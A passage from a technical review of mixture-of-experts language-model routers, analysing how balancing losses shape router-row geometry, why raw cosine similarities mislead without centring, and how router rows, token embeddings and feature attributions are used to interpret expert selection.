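Multiplying by x gives the gradient on row j. Every row now moves along every token, whether or not its expert ran. The loss pushes the rows of busy experts away from x and pulls the rows of idle ones towards it. (In a perfectly balanced batch, all the fⱼ are equal and the gradient vanishes.)

For the toy state, the probabilities over all four experts are 0.49, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.02. If the experts' shares of the load are 40%, 30%, 30% and 0%, the coefficients are 0.029 for row 1 and −0.013, −0.008 and −0.008 for rows 2, 3 and 4. So the step moves row 1 away from x and the other rows towards it, even though experts 3 and 4 did not run.

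Ahrac and colleagues expect this to make the rows more alike. Hidden states in a layer have a nonzero average, so if every token adds a little of its hidden state to every row, all the rows could end up containing the same average vector.

This argument has a gap, because the toy coefficients always sum to zero. Adding the same vector to every row leaves all softmax probabilities unchanged, so it cannot change the balancing loss, and the gradients on the rows must sum to zero. The same is true of the prediction loss in a softmax router, so neither loss can move the average row under plain gradient descent.

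### Two models that differ in how they balance

To test their prediction, Ahrac and colleagues trained two models, each with about a billion parameters, from the same starting point on about 50 billion tokens. Each had nine MoE layers with 64 routed experts, six of which ran per token, and hidden states with 1,024 entries. One model used bias-based balancing. The other used the auxiliary loss and a router z-loss, which penalizes large logits. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair of router rows in three layers.

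The last two columns of the table follow from the average pairwise cosine between rows. If N rows have equal lengths and an average pairwise cosine of m, the average row accounts for a share (1 + (N − 1)m)/N of their total squared length.

| Layer | Average cosine, auxiliary loss | Average cosine, bias-based | Share of average row, auxiliary loss | Share of average row, bias-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
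| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 64% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 64% | 19% |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 58% | 14% |

Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary loss makes distinct rows nearly three times more similar and "collapses" the router's geometry. They argue that the differences between experts' scores shrink relative to the shared component, which leaves the softmax less signal for distinguishing experts.

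That last step does not follow, because the shared component cancels in the softmax and its size relative to the differences does not matter. The same holds for the bias-based model, because Ahrac and colleagues add its offsets to the logits, where a common shift cannot change the order.

Centring the rows would remove the threefold difference between the two models whatever their routers had learned, because the average cosine between 64 centred rows of equal length is always −1/63, or about −0.016. The average raw cosine measures how large the mean row is, and in the experiment the mean row is much larger in the model with the auxiliary loss.

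The loss may still have harmed the part of the matrix that matters, for instance by shrinking the centred rows or squeezing them into fewer directions. Their lengths and singular values would show whether it did, as would the spread of their cosines around −0.016, but Ahrac and colleagues publish no figures for the centred rows. The two models' training perplexities, 15.09 with the auxiliary loss and 15.01 without it, suggest that any harm was slight.

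AdamW's rescaling is one of two likely causes of the larger average row. In the toy example, the balancing loss pushed one row strongly away from x and pulled three weakly towards it. If the optimiser makes all four steps about equally large, they no longer cancel, and the average row moves towards x. Busy experts dominate f̄, so most experts fall below it, and the average row should usually move in this direction. The explanation that Ahrac and colleagues give would then hold, but only with the optimiser as part of it.

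The z-loss is the other possible cause. Its derivative has the same sign for every logit, so it pushes all rows in the same direction. With 64 logits near zero, the log-normaliser is about 4.2, so the penalty pushes every row away from the average hidden state. Only the model with the auxiliary loss had a z-loss, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two losses. Ahrac and colleagues also trained a model with a weak balancing loss within each sequence and no z-loss, but they do not report its cosines, which would help separate these effects.

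Other work also suggests that the shared component is mostly harmless. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) trains routers with and without removing the part of each update that is common to all rows. The two versions behaved similarly, and both balanced the load better than AdamW did. Wang and colleagues' theorem on the shared direction μ is also consistent with this view, since it allows a large average row along μ. Their proof covers a router trained only to balance its load, so it describes a tendency in real models.

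### How to cluster the rows

Grouping the router rows in a layer can show which experts attract similar tokens. The usual first step is to compute a matrix of cosine similarities between every pair of rows. Hierarchical clustering then merges the two most similar experts, recomputes the similarities between groups and repeats, producing a tree that can be cut at any level. K-means instead needs the number of clusters in advance. It assigns each row to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

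The order of the merges depends on centring. These are the cosines for three pairs of toy experts under the original rows, the same rows with (5, 5, 0) added, and the centred rows:

| Pair of experts | Original rows | Shifted rows | Centred rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.986 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.71 | 0.986 | 0.08 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.999 | −0.08 |

In the original router, expert 2 is equally close to experts 1 and 3. After the shift, the algorithm would first merge experts 3 and 4. With centred rows, it merges experts 1 and 2 in both cases. Ordinary k-means avoids the problem because it uses distances between rows, and adding the same vector to every row leaves those distances unchanged. But many people first scale the rows to unit length, which brings the problem back.

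Cosine similarities between router rows also need a baseline. The cosine of two random vectors with d entries averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.022 for d = 2,048. A layer with 128 experts has 8,128 pairs, so the highest cosine would be about 0.08 by chance. Even this baseline is too low, because rows are sums of hidden states, which vary much more in some directions than in others. *Beyond Magnitude* (Xiros, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) examined a small model in which about 105 of 768 dimensions held half the variance. Unrelated rows built from such vectors will have larger cosines than random vectors. A better baseline would use random mixtures of the model's own hidden states.

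Co-selection, meaning how often two experts run for the same token, provides a check on the clusters. It needs a chance level too. If a router picked 8 of 128 experts at random, any given pair would run together for 0.34% of tokens. Rows with a high cosine should exceed this level, but they need not, because the covariance of two logits over a body of text is

Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = rᵢᵀ C rⱼ

where C is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Two rows can agree in directions in which the hidden states hardly vary, and their logits will then be almost unrelated. A cosine gives every direction equal importance, whereas C counts each one by how much real text uses it.

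Engineers cluster experts to merge or remove them, and their experience suggests that clusters of router rows are a poor guide to what experts do. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) uses hierarchical clustering of router rows as one of its grouping methods. It also cites an earlier result from the HC-SMoE method that grouping experts by their outputs works substantially better than grouping them by their weights or by router similarity. This makes sense because two experts can receive similar tokens and do different things with them.

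### What researchers have found in open models

Lo and colleagues compared the router rows of Mixtral-8x7B and Grok-1, which have 8 experts per layer, and DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 routed experts. In Mixtral, the cosine similarities between rows were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, far above chance, and rose noticeably in the last layer. In DeepSeekMoE the similarities fell with depth, and in Grok-1 they fell until the last few layers. Some of Grok-1's experts were unusually similar or dissimilar to all the others in their layer.

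Lo and colleagues interpret the fall in cosine similarity in DeepSeekMoE as a sign that deeper routers respond to the hidden state in more diverse ways. But they computed the cosines without subtracting the average row, so the fall may only mean that the average row is smaller in deeper layers. In Mixtral, an average cosine of 0.3 would mean that the average row accounts for about 39% of the rows' squared length, compared with 12.5% for eight random rows. Likewise, an expert whose row resembles all the others may just have a large shared component.

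More recent models do not show a consistent trend with depth. In *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) examined ten open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, including GPT-OSS, ERNIE-4.5 and several versions of Qwen3, and reported some "router collapse" in all ten. In OLMoE, the correlations between rows increased with depth, the opposite of what Lo and colleagues saw in DeepSeekMoE. In the two models of Ahrac and colleagues, the cosines were lowest in the last layer. Labzin and colleagues did centre the rows of four open models and found that these span N − 1 dimensions, which rules out identical rows but not near-duplicates.

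As a remedy, Do and colleagues build a second router. For each expert, they find the eigenvectors of its weight matrices that best match its router row, and average them to form its row in the second router. They then blend the two routers' probabilities. With all experts kept, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's average score on eight benchmarks from 48.8% to 55.2%. They tuned the blend on data from the tasks, which may account for part of the gain.

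The theoretical argument for blending is that it reduces the covariance between experts' logits. The argument assumes only that the added logits are uncorrelated with each other and with the original ones. Random noise also meets both conditions, so lower covariance alone is not evidence of better routing.

### Replacing learned rows with running averages

If rows mostly summarise their experts' tokens, then an explicit summary should route about as well. Ahrac and colleagues built such a router, based on k-means. Each expert has a centroid cᵢ instead of a learned row. After each small batch, the router updates it with the average x̄ᵢ of the hidden states assigned to that expert:

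cᵢ ← 0.99 cᵢ + 0.01 x̄ᵢ

Each expert's score for a token is the cosine between cᵢ and x plus a balancing offset, and the token goes to the six experts with the highest scores. No gradient reaches the router. The four models in the table share the billion-parameter design described above. Overload is the busiest expert's excess load as a fraction of the average load, so 0.037 means that the busiest expert receives 3.7% more tokens than average.

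| Router | Training perplexity | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on the Pile | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, auxiliary loss and z-loss | 15.09 | 20.54 | 11.82 | 0.526 |
| Learned, offsets and a weak loss within sequences | 15.03 | 20.44 | 11.77 | 0.102 |
| Learned, offsets only | 15.01 | 20.40 | 11.76 | 0.084 |
| Running averages, offsets only | 15.40 | 21.01 | 12.09 | 0.037 |

The running averages balance the load best but raise training perplexity by 2.6%. Ahrac and colleagues infer that tracking centroids is a substantial part of what learned routers do.

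The inference is weaker than it looks, because a fixed random router can also do well. *Self-Routing* (Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli, 2026) trained small language models with eight experts per layer, including one model whose random router matrix never changed. That model's perplexity on WikiText was 27.0, compared with 26.7 for a model with a learned router. Perplexity rose to 34.6 when experts were chosen at random on every pass. The rest of a network can evidently adapt to many kinds of router as long as similar hidden states keep going to the same experts. The k-means result therefore shows that averages are good enough to route with, but not that learned rows resemble averages. Comparing each row with the average of its expert's tokens would test that directly.

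The k-means router's loss is 0.061 higher than that of the learned router with offsets on the rarest tenth of the tokens to be predicted, and about equal on the most frequent ones. It is 0.044 higher where the sixth and seventh experts have nearly the same score, but only 0.016 higher where the gap is widest. Learned routers have hardly any extra loss in close cases. This fits the signed sum derived above, since a learned row, unlike a plain average, can subtract the tokens that a competing expert handles better, which sharpens the boundary between the two experts. The evidence on rare tokens is less direct, because the router processes the token before the one being predicted.

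### Routers designed to be readable

Some researchers have changed the router to make its decisions easier to inspect. The table compares each of three such designs with a learned linear router from the same study. The studies use different models and data, so the figures are not comparable between rows.

| Router | Score of expert i | Result, with the learned linear router's in brackets |
|---|---|---|
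| Cosine routing | Cosine between a compressed hidden state and the expert's centroid | Perplexity 33.9 (32.8) |
| Self-Routing | One fixed coordinate of the hidden state | WikiText perplexity 27.4 (26.7) |
| Contrastive routing | Affinity for the token minus affinity for an average token | Benchmark accuracy 42.2% (41.6%) |

Cosine routing began as a remedy for representation collapse, Chi and colleagues' 2022 term for a failure in which experts remain undifferentiated and redundant. According to *Statistical Advantages of Perturbing Cosine Router in Mixture of Experts* (2024), they replaced the inner product with a cosine to stop a few experts from dominating. The benefits of cosine routing are inconsistent. When Xiros and colleagues reproduced the method, it scored lower than a standard router when each used one expert per token (40.5% against 41.6%) and slightly higher when each used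 two (42.1% against 41.8%).

Fixing the length of each centroid makes the router easier to interpret, because the raw cosines that were misleading in a linear router become meaningful. The scores of two experts with unit-length centroids can differ by at most √(2 − 2 cos), which is 1.32 for a cosine of 0.13 and 0.86 for a cosine of 0.63. A large shared component therefore does reduce how far apart the router can score two experts.

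*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) makes the stronger claim that people can read an expert's speciality directly from its centroid. The models studied have 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 tiny experts per layer, each with one input vector and one output vector. Ternovtsii and Bilak labelled each expert by the words its output vector promotes. About 15% of the experts had a clear single theme, such as European capitals or cardinal numbers, while 65% were moderately polysemantic.

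These labels come from the experts' output vectors, so they don't show that the centroids are readable. The same method would work in a model with a linear router, but for that kind of model Ternovtsii and Bilak searched for experts by running prompts through it. They steered both kinds of model towards a topic, by 107% for words about time with cosine routing and by 293% for geographical words with linear routing. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) found that cosine routing gave experts somewhat narrower vocabularies than standard routing, but comparable semantic specialisation.

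In Self-Routing, Mohamud and colleagues remove the router matrix and use N reserved coordinates of the hidden state as the N logits. This is equivalent to a linear router with fixed rows, each containing a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The router-visible part of the hidden state is therefore known in advance, but the rows contain no information about the experts, so clustering them would be pointless. Any information a learned router might store in its rows has to be in the hidden states instead.

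The method did slightly better than a learned router on three of five tests, tied on one and was worse on WikiText. It also spread tokens more evenly without any balancing loss. Its normalised entropy of expert use was 0.72, compared with 0.62 for the learned router, where 1 would be perfectly even. Mohamud and colleagues show that tokens for different experts form clearer groups in the reserved coordinates than in others, and take this as a sign that the model puts routing information there. However, some separation is inevitable because a token's top expert is by definition the one whose reserved coordinate is largest.

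Contrastive routing starts from the common component of the tokens. Xiros and colleagues keep a running average x̄ of the layer's hidden states. A shared matrix turns each token into a 64-entry key K(x), and a separate matrix for each expert turns it into a query Qᵢ(x), with both scaled to length 1. The logit is

zᵢ = (Qᵢ(x) − Qᵢ(x̄)) · K(x) / √64

Subtracting an average token is different from subtracting the average row. In an ordinary linear router, subtracting the average token x̄ only adds a fixed offset to each expert's logit, because W(x − x̄) = Wx − Wx̄. In contrastive routing, the subtracted term also depends on the token, through K(x).

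Xiros and colleagues tested this in models with eight experts per layer, mainly with 182 million active parameters. Replacing the running average with zero reduced accuracy from 42.2% to 41.1%. Contrastive routing sent words of the same part of speech to fewer experts than a standard router did, especially for function words such as prepositions and conjunctions.

In these models, the balancing loss made the experts' query matrices less similar. Their average cosine was −0.026 with the loss and −0.004 without it. The lowest possible value for eight experts is −0.143. A negative value would be expected from the balancing gradient alone, because it pushes busy and idle experts in opposite directions. Ahrac and colleagues found that the loss had the opposite effect on the similarity of raw router rows.

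Xiros and colleagues' explanation for the method's success is doubtful. They report that subtracting the running average raises the largest principal component's share of the variance from 8% to 38%, and conclude that the subtraction removes a shared background. Subtracting a constant vector cannot change variance measured around the mean. If the variance is measured around zero, subtracting the true average could raise the share to at most 8/92, or about 9%. The running average must therefore have differed from the average of the tokens they measured, so subtracting it may have added a common vector.

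Contrastive routing is also harder to interpret than the linear router it replaces. Each expert has a 64 × 768 matrix instead of a single row of 768 numbers. The token enters the logit twice, through the query and the key, so the logit is no longer a sum of separate contributions from the coordinates of the hidden state.

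## Comparing router rows with token embeddings

An ordinary linear router gives a score to any vector of the right length, even one that never occurs as a hidden state. Token embeddings have the right length, and unlike most vectors inside a model, each corresponds to a known piece of text. A researcher can therefore score the whole vocabulary against every router row and list the highest-scoring tokens for each row, without running the model. These lists are a reliable guide to the experts only to the extent that the layer's hidden states resemble the token embeddings.

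### From a row to a list of tokens

Let eₜ be the embedding of token t, γ the learned gains of the layer's normalisation, and r̄ the average router row. The score of token t for expert i is

sᵢₜ = (rᵢ − r̄) · (γ ⊙ eₜ) / RMS(eₜ)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This is the usual routing step with the embedding in place of the hidden state, except that it subtracts the average row. Sorting one expert's scores over the vocabulary gives its top tokens.

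Subtracting the average row matters more here than in routing. The average row cannot change which expert scores highest for a token, but it adds more to some tokens' scores than to others', so it can change which tokens rank highest for an expert. The table shows the toy router's scores for an invented vocabulary of four tokens, with centred scores in brackets. The vectors already include normalisation and gains, and omit the third coordinate because it has no effect.

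| Token | Vector | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, 1.6) | 4 (1.8) | 3.6 (1.4) | 3.2 (1.0) | −2 (−4.2) |
| Paris | (1.5, −0.5) | 3 (2.6) | 1 (0.6) | −1 (−1.4) | −1.5 (−1.9) |
| seven | (−0.5, 1.5) | −1 (−1.9) | 1 (0.1) | 3 (2.1) | 0.5 (−0.4) |
| ing | (−1.5, −0.5) | −3 (−1.9) | −2 (−0.9) | −1 (0.1) | 1.5 (2.6) |

With raw scores, the top token of experts 1, 2 and 3 is "the", but centring the scores changes expert 1's top token to "Paris" and expert 3's to "seven". Where the average row is large, as in the model that Ahrac and colleagues trained with an auxiliary loss, different experts' top-token lists based on raw scores could look much alike.

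Dividing by the RMS has a similar role. It scales all of a token's scores equally, but without it, tokens with long embeddings would take up too many places in the lists.

A token can also be at the top of an expert's list without going to that expert. "The" is expert 2's top token, but expert 1 scores higher on it. If the toy router picked only one expert per token, expert 2 would never run for this vocabulary. So we also need to check which experts the router picks for each listed token.

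Coherent lists are also weak evidence on their own. Related words tend to have similar embeddings, so even a random mixture of embeddings may produce a list of related words. A fair test would compare the lists from router rows with lists from such mixtures.

### Using the output vocabulary instead

The same calculation works with the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final hidden state. Interpretability researchers often project internal vectors through this matrix to see which tokens they promote, a technique known as the logit lens.

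Comparing a router row with unembedding vectors means something different from comparing it with input embeddings. The model adds a token's input embedding to the hidden state, so the embedding's product with a router row is a contribution to a router logit. The model multiplies the hidden state by both unembedding vectors and router rows. The product of an unembedding vector and a router row therefore shows whether the output layer and the router respond to similar directions, but it doesn't contribute to any logit. Some models use the same matrix for input embeddings and unembedding, which makes the two interpretations easy to confuse.

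The output side also has its own normalisation gains, which can be extreme. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) projects emotion directions onto the vocabulary of Gemma-2, a Google model without experts. Gemma-2 multiplies each coordinate by 1 plus a learned weight, and in the final normalisation those weights range from about −1.1 to 81.5. Without the gains, a projection would treat a coordinate that the model multiplies by 82 the same as one it nearly deletes. Router inputs have different gains, which may be milder, but researchers have to check them in each layer.

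Ternovtsii and Bilak used the logit lens on the output vectors of experts. It suits these vectors because the model adds them to the hidden state. But an expert that promotes the names of capitals is not necessarily the one that processes those names.

### Why the embedding fades with depth

By the time a hidden state reaches a router, it is the token's embedding plus the outputs of every earlier layer and of the attention step just before the router. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, use this to split each router logit into a sum. For a component c, such as the embedding or the output of one attention layer, the contribution to expert i's logit is

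rᵢ · (γ ⊙ c) / RMS(h)

where h is the whole hidden state before normalisation. When c is the embedding, this is the row-by-embedding score on a different scale (and without centring). A token list ignores all the other terms. Even in the first layer it leaves one out, because attention has already mixed in information from earlier tokens.

In deep layers, training builds the router rows from hidden states of which the token embedding is only a small part. Alignment experiments in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* found that the signal visible to the router changes coordinates from layer to layer. Token lists, however, use the embedding's coordinates at every layer.

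The vocabulary may become relevant again near the output, where the model has to turn the hidden state into a prediction. Late hidden states should then resemble the unembedding vector of the next token. If a router row in the last layer favoured the names of capitals, its expert might run on "is" in "the capital of France is" rather than on "Paris".

### The closest thing to a direct measurement

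Few studies seem to have measured how well router rows align with token embeddings in trained models. Li and colleagues come closest, having computed the embedding's contribution to every expert's logit for 32-token web passages in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B.

In OLMoE and Qwen3, each token's contributions were collected into one vector. On a map that places similar vectors close together, tokens mostly grouped by part of speech. Function words such as determiners and conjunctions formed isolated clusters, while nouns, verbs and other content words overlapped.

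Part of this pattern is unavoidable. Every occurrence of "the" has the same embedding, so their contributions within a layer differ only in scale. A frequent function word will therefore form a clump whatever the router has learned. "Drink" has one embedding whether it is a noun or a verb, so the map mixes those two labels. Plotting each vocabulary item once would give better evidence that the rows encode parts of speech.

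Position can affect these scores through normalisation alone. In OLMoE, the first tokens of the passages formed a separate cluster, even though a token's embedding is the same wherever it appears. Li and colleagues suspect that large layer outputs at the first position change the RMS, which in turn changes all the contributions.

The embedding's influence on routing can be measured by the variance of its contributions across experts. This measure works well because a contribution that is equal for all experts has no effect on selection and has zero variance. In OLMoE, the variance was high in the first two MoE layers and then fell rapidly.

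The variance can fall even if the rows do not turn away from the embeddings, because the RMS of the whole hidden state is in the denominator and tends to grow as layers add their outputs. If the RMS doubled, the variance would drop to a quarter even with identical rows. This hardly matters for predicting routing, since the embedding's influence shrinks either way. But a measurement of alignment should use cosines between centred rows and gain-scaled embeddings, which do not depend on that growth.

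Comparing router rows with token embeddings cannot detect how the outputs of earlier experts influence routing. From OLMoE's fifth MoE layer on, the outputs of earlier MoE layers usually influenced routing more than attention outputs did. When Li and colleagues removed the contribution of one expert in the second MoE layer to later routers' logits, the ranking of the top experts changed much more than when they removed that of any other expert in the same layer. This held in all three later layers they checked, including the last.

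Li and colleagues do not list the top tokens of any row, so their results leave open how readable such lists would be.

### What researchers learned by counting selections

Most evidence about tokens and experts comes from running text through a model and counting which experts process each token. These counts show how well token identity predicts routing, which limits how useful a list of tokens for a router row could be. They cannot show that the row aligns with a token embedding, because they reflect the whole hidden state.

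Early studies suggested that a token's identity predicts much of its routing. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (March 2024) analysed their own OpenMoE models and checkpoints of Mixtral and DeepSeek, and used "context-independent specialization" as a heading. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) notes that the OpenMoE and OLMoE papers had found that a token often goes to the same expert regardless of context, and that the Mixtral paper had reported signs of syntactic specialisation. These were side findings in broader work on training models.

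Later examples show more influence from context. Wang and colleagues compared the experts that GPT-OSS-20B selected for the word "apple" in everyday and programming contexts. The selections overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. They found a similar pattern for a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. In one of Ternovtsii and Bilak's small cosine-routed models, only 14% of the experts used for "bank" in the first two of three routing steps were the same in "muddy river bank" and "the central bank".

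Wang and colleagues attribute the OpenMoE result to insufficient training, but they don't test this. The findings may be compatible. A token can go to the same expert more often than chance across a large body of text and still go to different experts in contexts chosen to give it sharply different meanings. To settle this, researchers would have to measure, layer by layer, how often the same token shares experts across contexts and how often different tokens share experts within one context.

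In early layers, router weights and expert selections both provide evidence that routing depends on token identity. The first layers of DeepSeek-V4 are an extreme case, since they choose experts by hashing the token ID.

### Parts of speech

Antoine and colleagues ran 5,000 English sentences through six models, all released by 2024. For each part of speech in each layer, they found the k experts that processed the most of its tokens, where k is the number of experts that run per token, and measured those experts' share. They also trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from the experts it visited in all layers.

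| Model | Experts run per token | Share if uniform | Observed share | Part-of-speech accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 25.0% | 51.9% | 86% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25.0% | 50.2% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 48.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 6 of 64 | 9.4% | 43.6% | 80% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 6.7% | 38.9% | 82% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 48.8% | 75% |

Punctuation was the most concentrated category in some cases. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handled 84.5% of it. For nouns, the figure was 61.2% in their most concentrated layer. In three of the models, dropping the first layers from the predictor's input reduced accuracy more than dropping the last ones, which fits with the embedding fading in later layers.

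The gap between the uniform and observed shares overstates specialisation. If a few experts process a large share of all tokens, they will also process a large share of the nouns, so their share of all tokens would be a better baseline. Antoine and colleagues also compared each expert's mix of parts of speech with that of the whole text, which avoids this problem, and found differences in every model. The average difference was smallest in DBRX and largest in Qwen1.5-MoE.

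The prediction accuracies are less impressive than they look, because guessing each word's most common part of speech, without routing information, is right 91% of the time, more often than any of the six predictors. Antoine and colleagues point out that the predictors never receive the word itself. But they split the data by token, so the same words can occur in both the training and test sets. A predictor could therefore learn to recognise words by their expert paths and recall their usual part of speech. Testing on words absent from training, or on words such as "drink" whose part of speech varies, would distinguish knowledge of syntax from recognition of words.

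Word frequency is another possible confound, because function words are also the most common words. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared function words, the 50 most frequent content words and rarer content words in their model. In all eight layers, routing separated function words from content words better than it separated frequent words from rare ones, and the difference tended to grow with depth. They also tested 15 pairs, each made up of a function word and a content word of similar frequency, and routing separated them in every layer. This second test adds little evidence, because routing might separate any two different words and they didn't test pairs of content words as a control.

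### Token identity, language and position

In 2026, Ye and colleagues directly measured how much the router can detect about a token's surface features. They studied six models, most of them newer than those of Antoine and colleagues. They trained probes on the visible and blind parts of the hidden state to predict the language of the text, the token's identity and its position in the sequence. Because these features have different numbers of categories, they compared them using normalised mutual information, which runs from 0% when the input gives no information about the label to 100% when the input determines the label.

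In all six models, the blind part contained more information about each of the three features. The gap was widest in the middle layers and narrower in the first and last ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that language, token identity and position do not drive expert selection in the middle layers.

As with the same paper's next-layer probes, the comparison favours the blind part because it is much larger. Size does not explain the depth pattern as easily, because the visible part has about the same number of dimensions in every layer of a model, yet it has less surface information in the middle layers. For language, the blind part does not show a comparable drop, so the information is still in the hidden state, in directions that do not affect the router's output.

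The token probe covers only 100 token types, so it provides little evidence about rare words. The visible parts must also carry some information about token identity, because expert selections depend almost entirely on those parts, and Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most of a text from the selections alone. Their decoder could combine selections from many layers, including the first and last, and from neighbouring tokens, so any single middle layer could still carry very little token information.

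Ye and colleagues clustered the visible parts, the blind parts and the full hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B separately in layers 8 to 16, then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. Ten tokens sampled from a group included an average of 1.1 different token types when clustered by the blind part, 1.4 by the full state and 4.3 by the visible part. The middle routers therefore seem to treat many different tokens alike, although the visible part's small size may explain some of the difference here too.

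These results are compatible with the older part-of-speech findings. Ye and colleagues did not probe part of speech, and a router could respond to a word's grammatical role regardless of which word it is. But the results are a reason not to use token lists in middle layers, where the list would describe the property that the router detects least.

### One colon, three routes

A token list doesn't distinguish between different uses of the same token, and the colon is a simple example. Ye and colleagues had several language models write texts in which a colon marks a type in program code ("a: int"), introduces a list, or separates hours from minutes ("09:30"). They traced the top-scoring expert for 500 colons through all 48 MoE layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the three uses followed visibly different paths.

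All 500 colons have the same embedding, so a token list gives them the same scores in any given layer. Suppose the toy model's colon has the embedding (1, 0.5, 3), again with normalisation already applied. The list assigns it to experts 1 and 2. But if attention adds (−0.5, 0.5, 0) when digits precede the colon, the state becomes (0.5, 1, 3) and experts 2 and 3 run instead.

Ye and colleagues' suggestion that the colon's grammatical function causes the three routes is less certain. Colons in type annotations occur in program code, and colons in times of day stand between digits, so the model could be responding to the kind of document or to the neighbouring tokens. The evidence also consists of diagrams, with no measure of how much the paths overlap. Testing a time of day inside a Python comment would help to separate these explanations, because its colon separates hours from minutes but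 appears in a code document.

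## Explaining in words why a token goes to an expert

The colon takes three routes, but the routes alone do not show what in the hidden state sends it to its experts in each case. Because a router logit is linear in the normalised hidden state, a researcher can split it into contributions from earlier layers, or from features described in plain English. The split is easy to compute, but it is harder to show that the descriptions are right and that they would not fit just any small enough group of tokens equally well.

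### Tracing a logit to earlier layers

When digits preceded the toy model's colon, its hidden state was (0.5, 1, 3), the sum of the embedding and an attention output. The inner products of these two vectors with the router rows are their contributions to the logits:

| Component | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, 0.5, 3) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Attention output (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
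| Logit | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

The embedding alone would select experts 1 and 2. Attention lowers expert 1 and raises expert 3, so experts 2 and 3 run.

Li and colleagues split logits in this way into contributions from every earlier layer of four open models, and then from single attention heads and experts. Splitting a head's contribution further by the token it comes from makes it possible to trace part of a logit to one earlier word. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain heads in OLMoE attend to "Mary" and promote it as the next word. These heads' contributions from "Mary" also influenced the last router more than the contributions of heads with no clear role in the task did.

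Their measure of influence is the variance of a component's contributions across experts, which is only a rough guide to selection. In the toy example, the variance is 1.30 for the embedding and 0.55 for attention, even though attention gets expert 3 selected. Two thirds of the embedding's variance comes from expert 4, which is far from being selected.

Li and colleagues also read a positive contribution as promoting an expert and a negative one as inhibiting it. They find that many heads in OLMoE mostly inhibit, and that inhibition reaches across more layers than promotion. But these signs depend on the average router row. Adding (5, 0, 0) to every toy row changes attention's contributions to −3.5, −2.5, −1.5 and −2. Attention then seems to inhibit all four experts, although the routing is unchanged. Centring the rows first would remove this ambiguity.

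A few experts have an unusually large influence on later routers. In OLMoE, expert 9 in the second MoE layer and expert 14 in the fifth stand out. When Li and colleagues set expert 9's output to zero, the strong influence of both layers disappeared. When they did the same to expert 14, the fifth layer's influence disappeared and the second layer's almost did. They conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 and that the two have to act together.

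The second result must come from normalization, because expert 14 runs three layers later and cannot change what the second layer has already written. The model divides each contribution by the RMS of the whole hidden state, and this divisor must have grown when expert 14's output was missing. So expert 14 probably cancels a large part of the hidden state, perhaps the part that expert 9 wrote. If so, the two experts' contributions to later logits are large but partly opposite, and the variance of either one overstates their joint effect on routing.

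A component's contribution to a logit can also differ from the effect of removing it, because removal changes what the later layers compute. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) compares attribution scores with the measured effects of removal. In MoE models based on SmolLM2 and Gemma, scores from a method it credits to "Li et al. (2026)", most likely the one discussed here, had rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.62 with those effects. Multiplying each component by the gradient of the target, which takes the intermediate layers into account, raised the correlations to 0.72 and 0.78.

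Routing also causes problems for gradient methods, because the output can jump when the expert selection changes. Integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and the attributions should sum to the total change in the output. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) finds that this sum is off in an MoE model that recomputes its routing along the path, and that freezing the expert selection reduces the discrepancy. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), predictions of the effect of replacing one expert with another improved when they included the experts that later routers would then select.

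### From features to a description

Sparse autoencoder features come closer to an explanation in words than a statement like "attention raised expert 3's logit by 1", because a person or a language model can describe the texts that activate each feature. If the autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of feature directions d_f with strengths z_f, each feature adds roughly z_f (rᵢ · d_f) to expert i's logit, ignoring normalisation.

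*RouterInterp*, by Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, turns this into a method for describing experts. It first finds the features that matter most for selecting each expert. An expert runs when its logit exceeds a threshold τᵢ, the k-th largest logit among the other experts, so the quantity to explain is the margin

mᵢ = zᵢ − τᵢ

To estimate how much the margin mᵢ would fall without feature f, the method multiplies z_f by the inner product of d_f and the gradient of mᵢ. The margin has an advantage over the raw logit because any contribution that is the same for every expert cancels.

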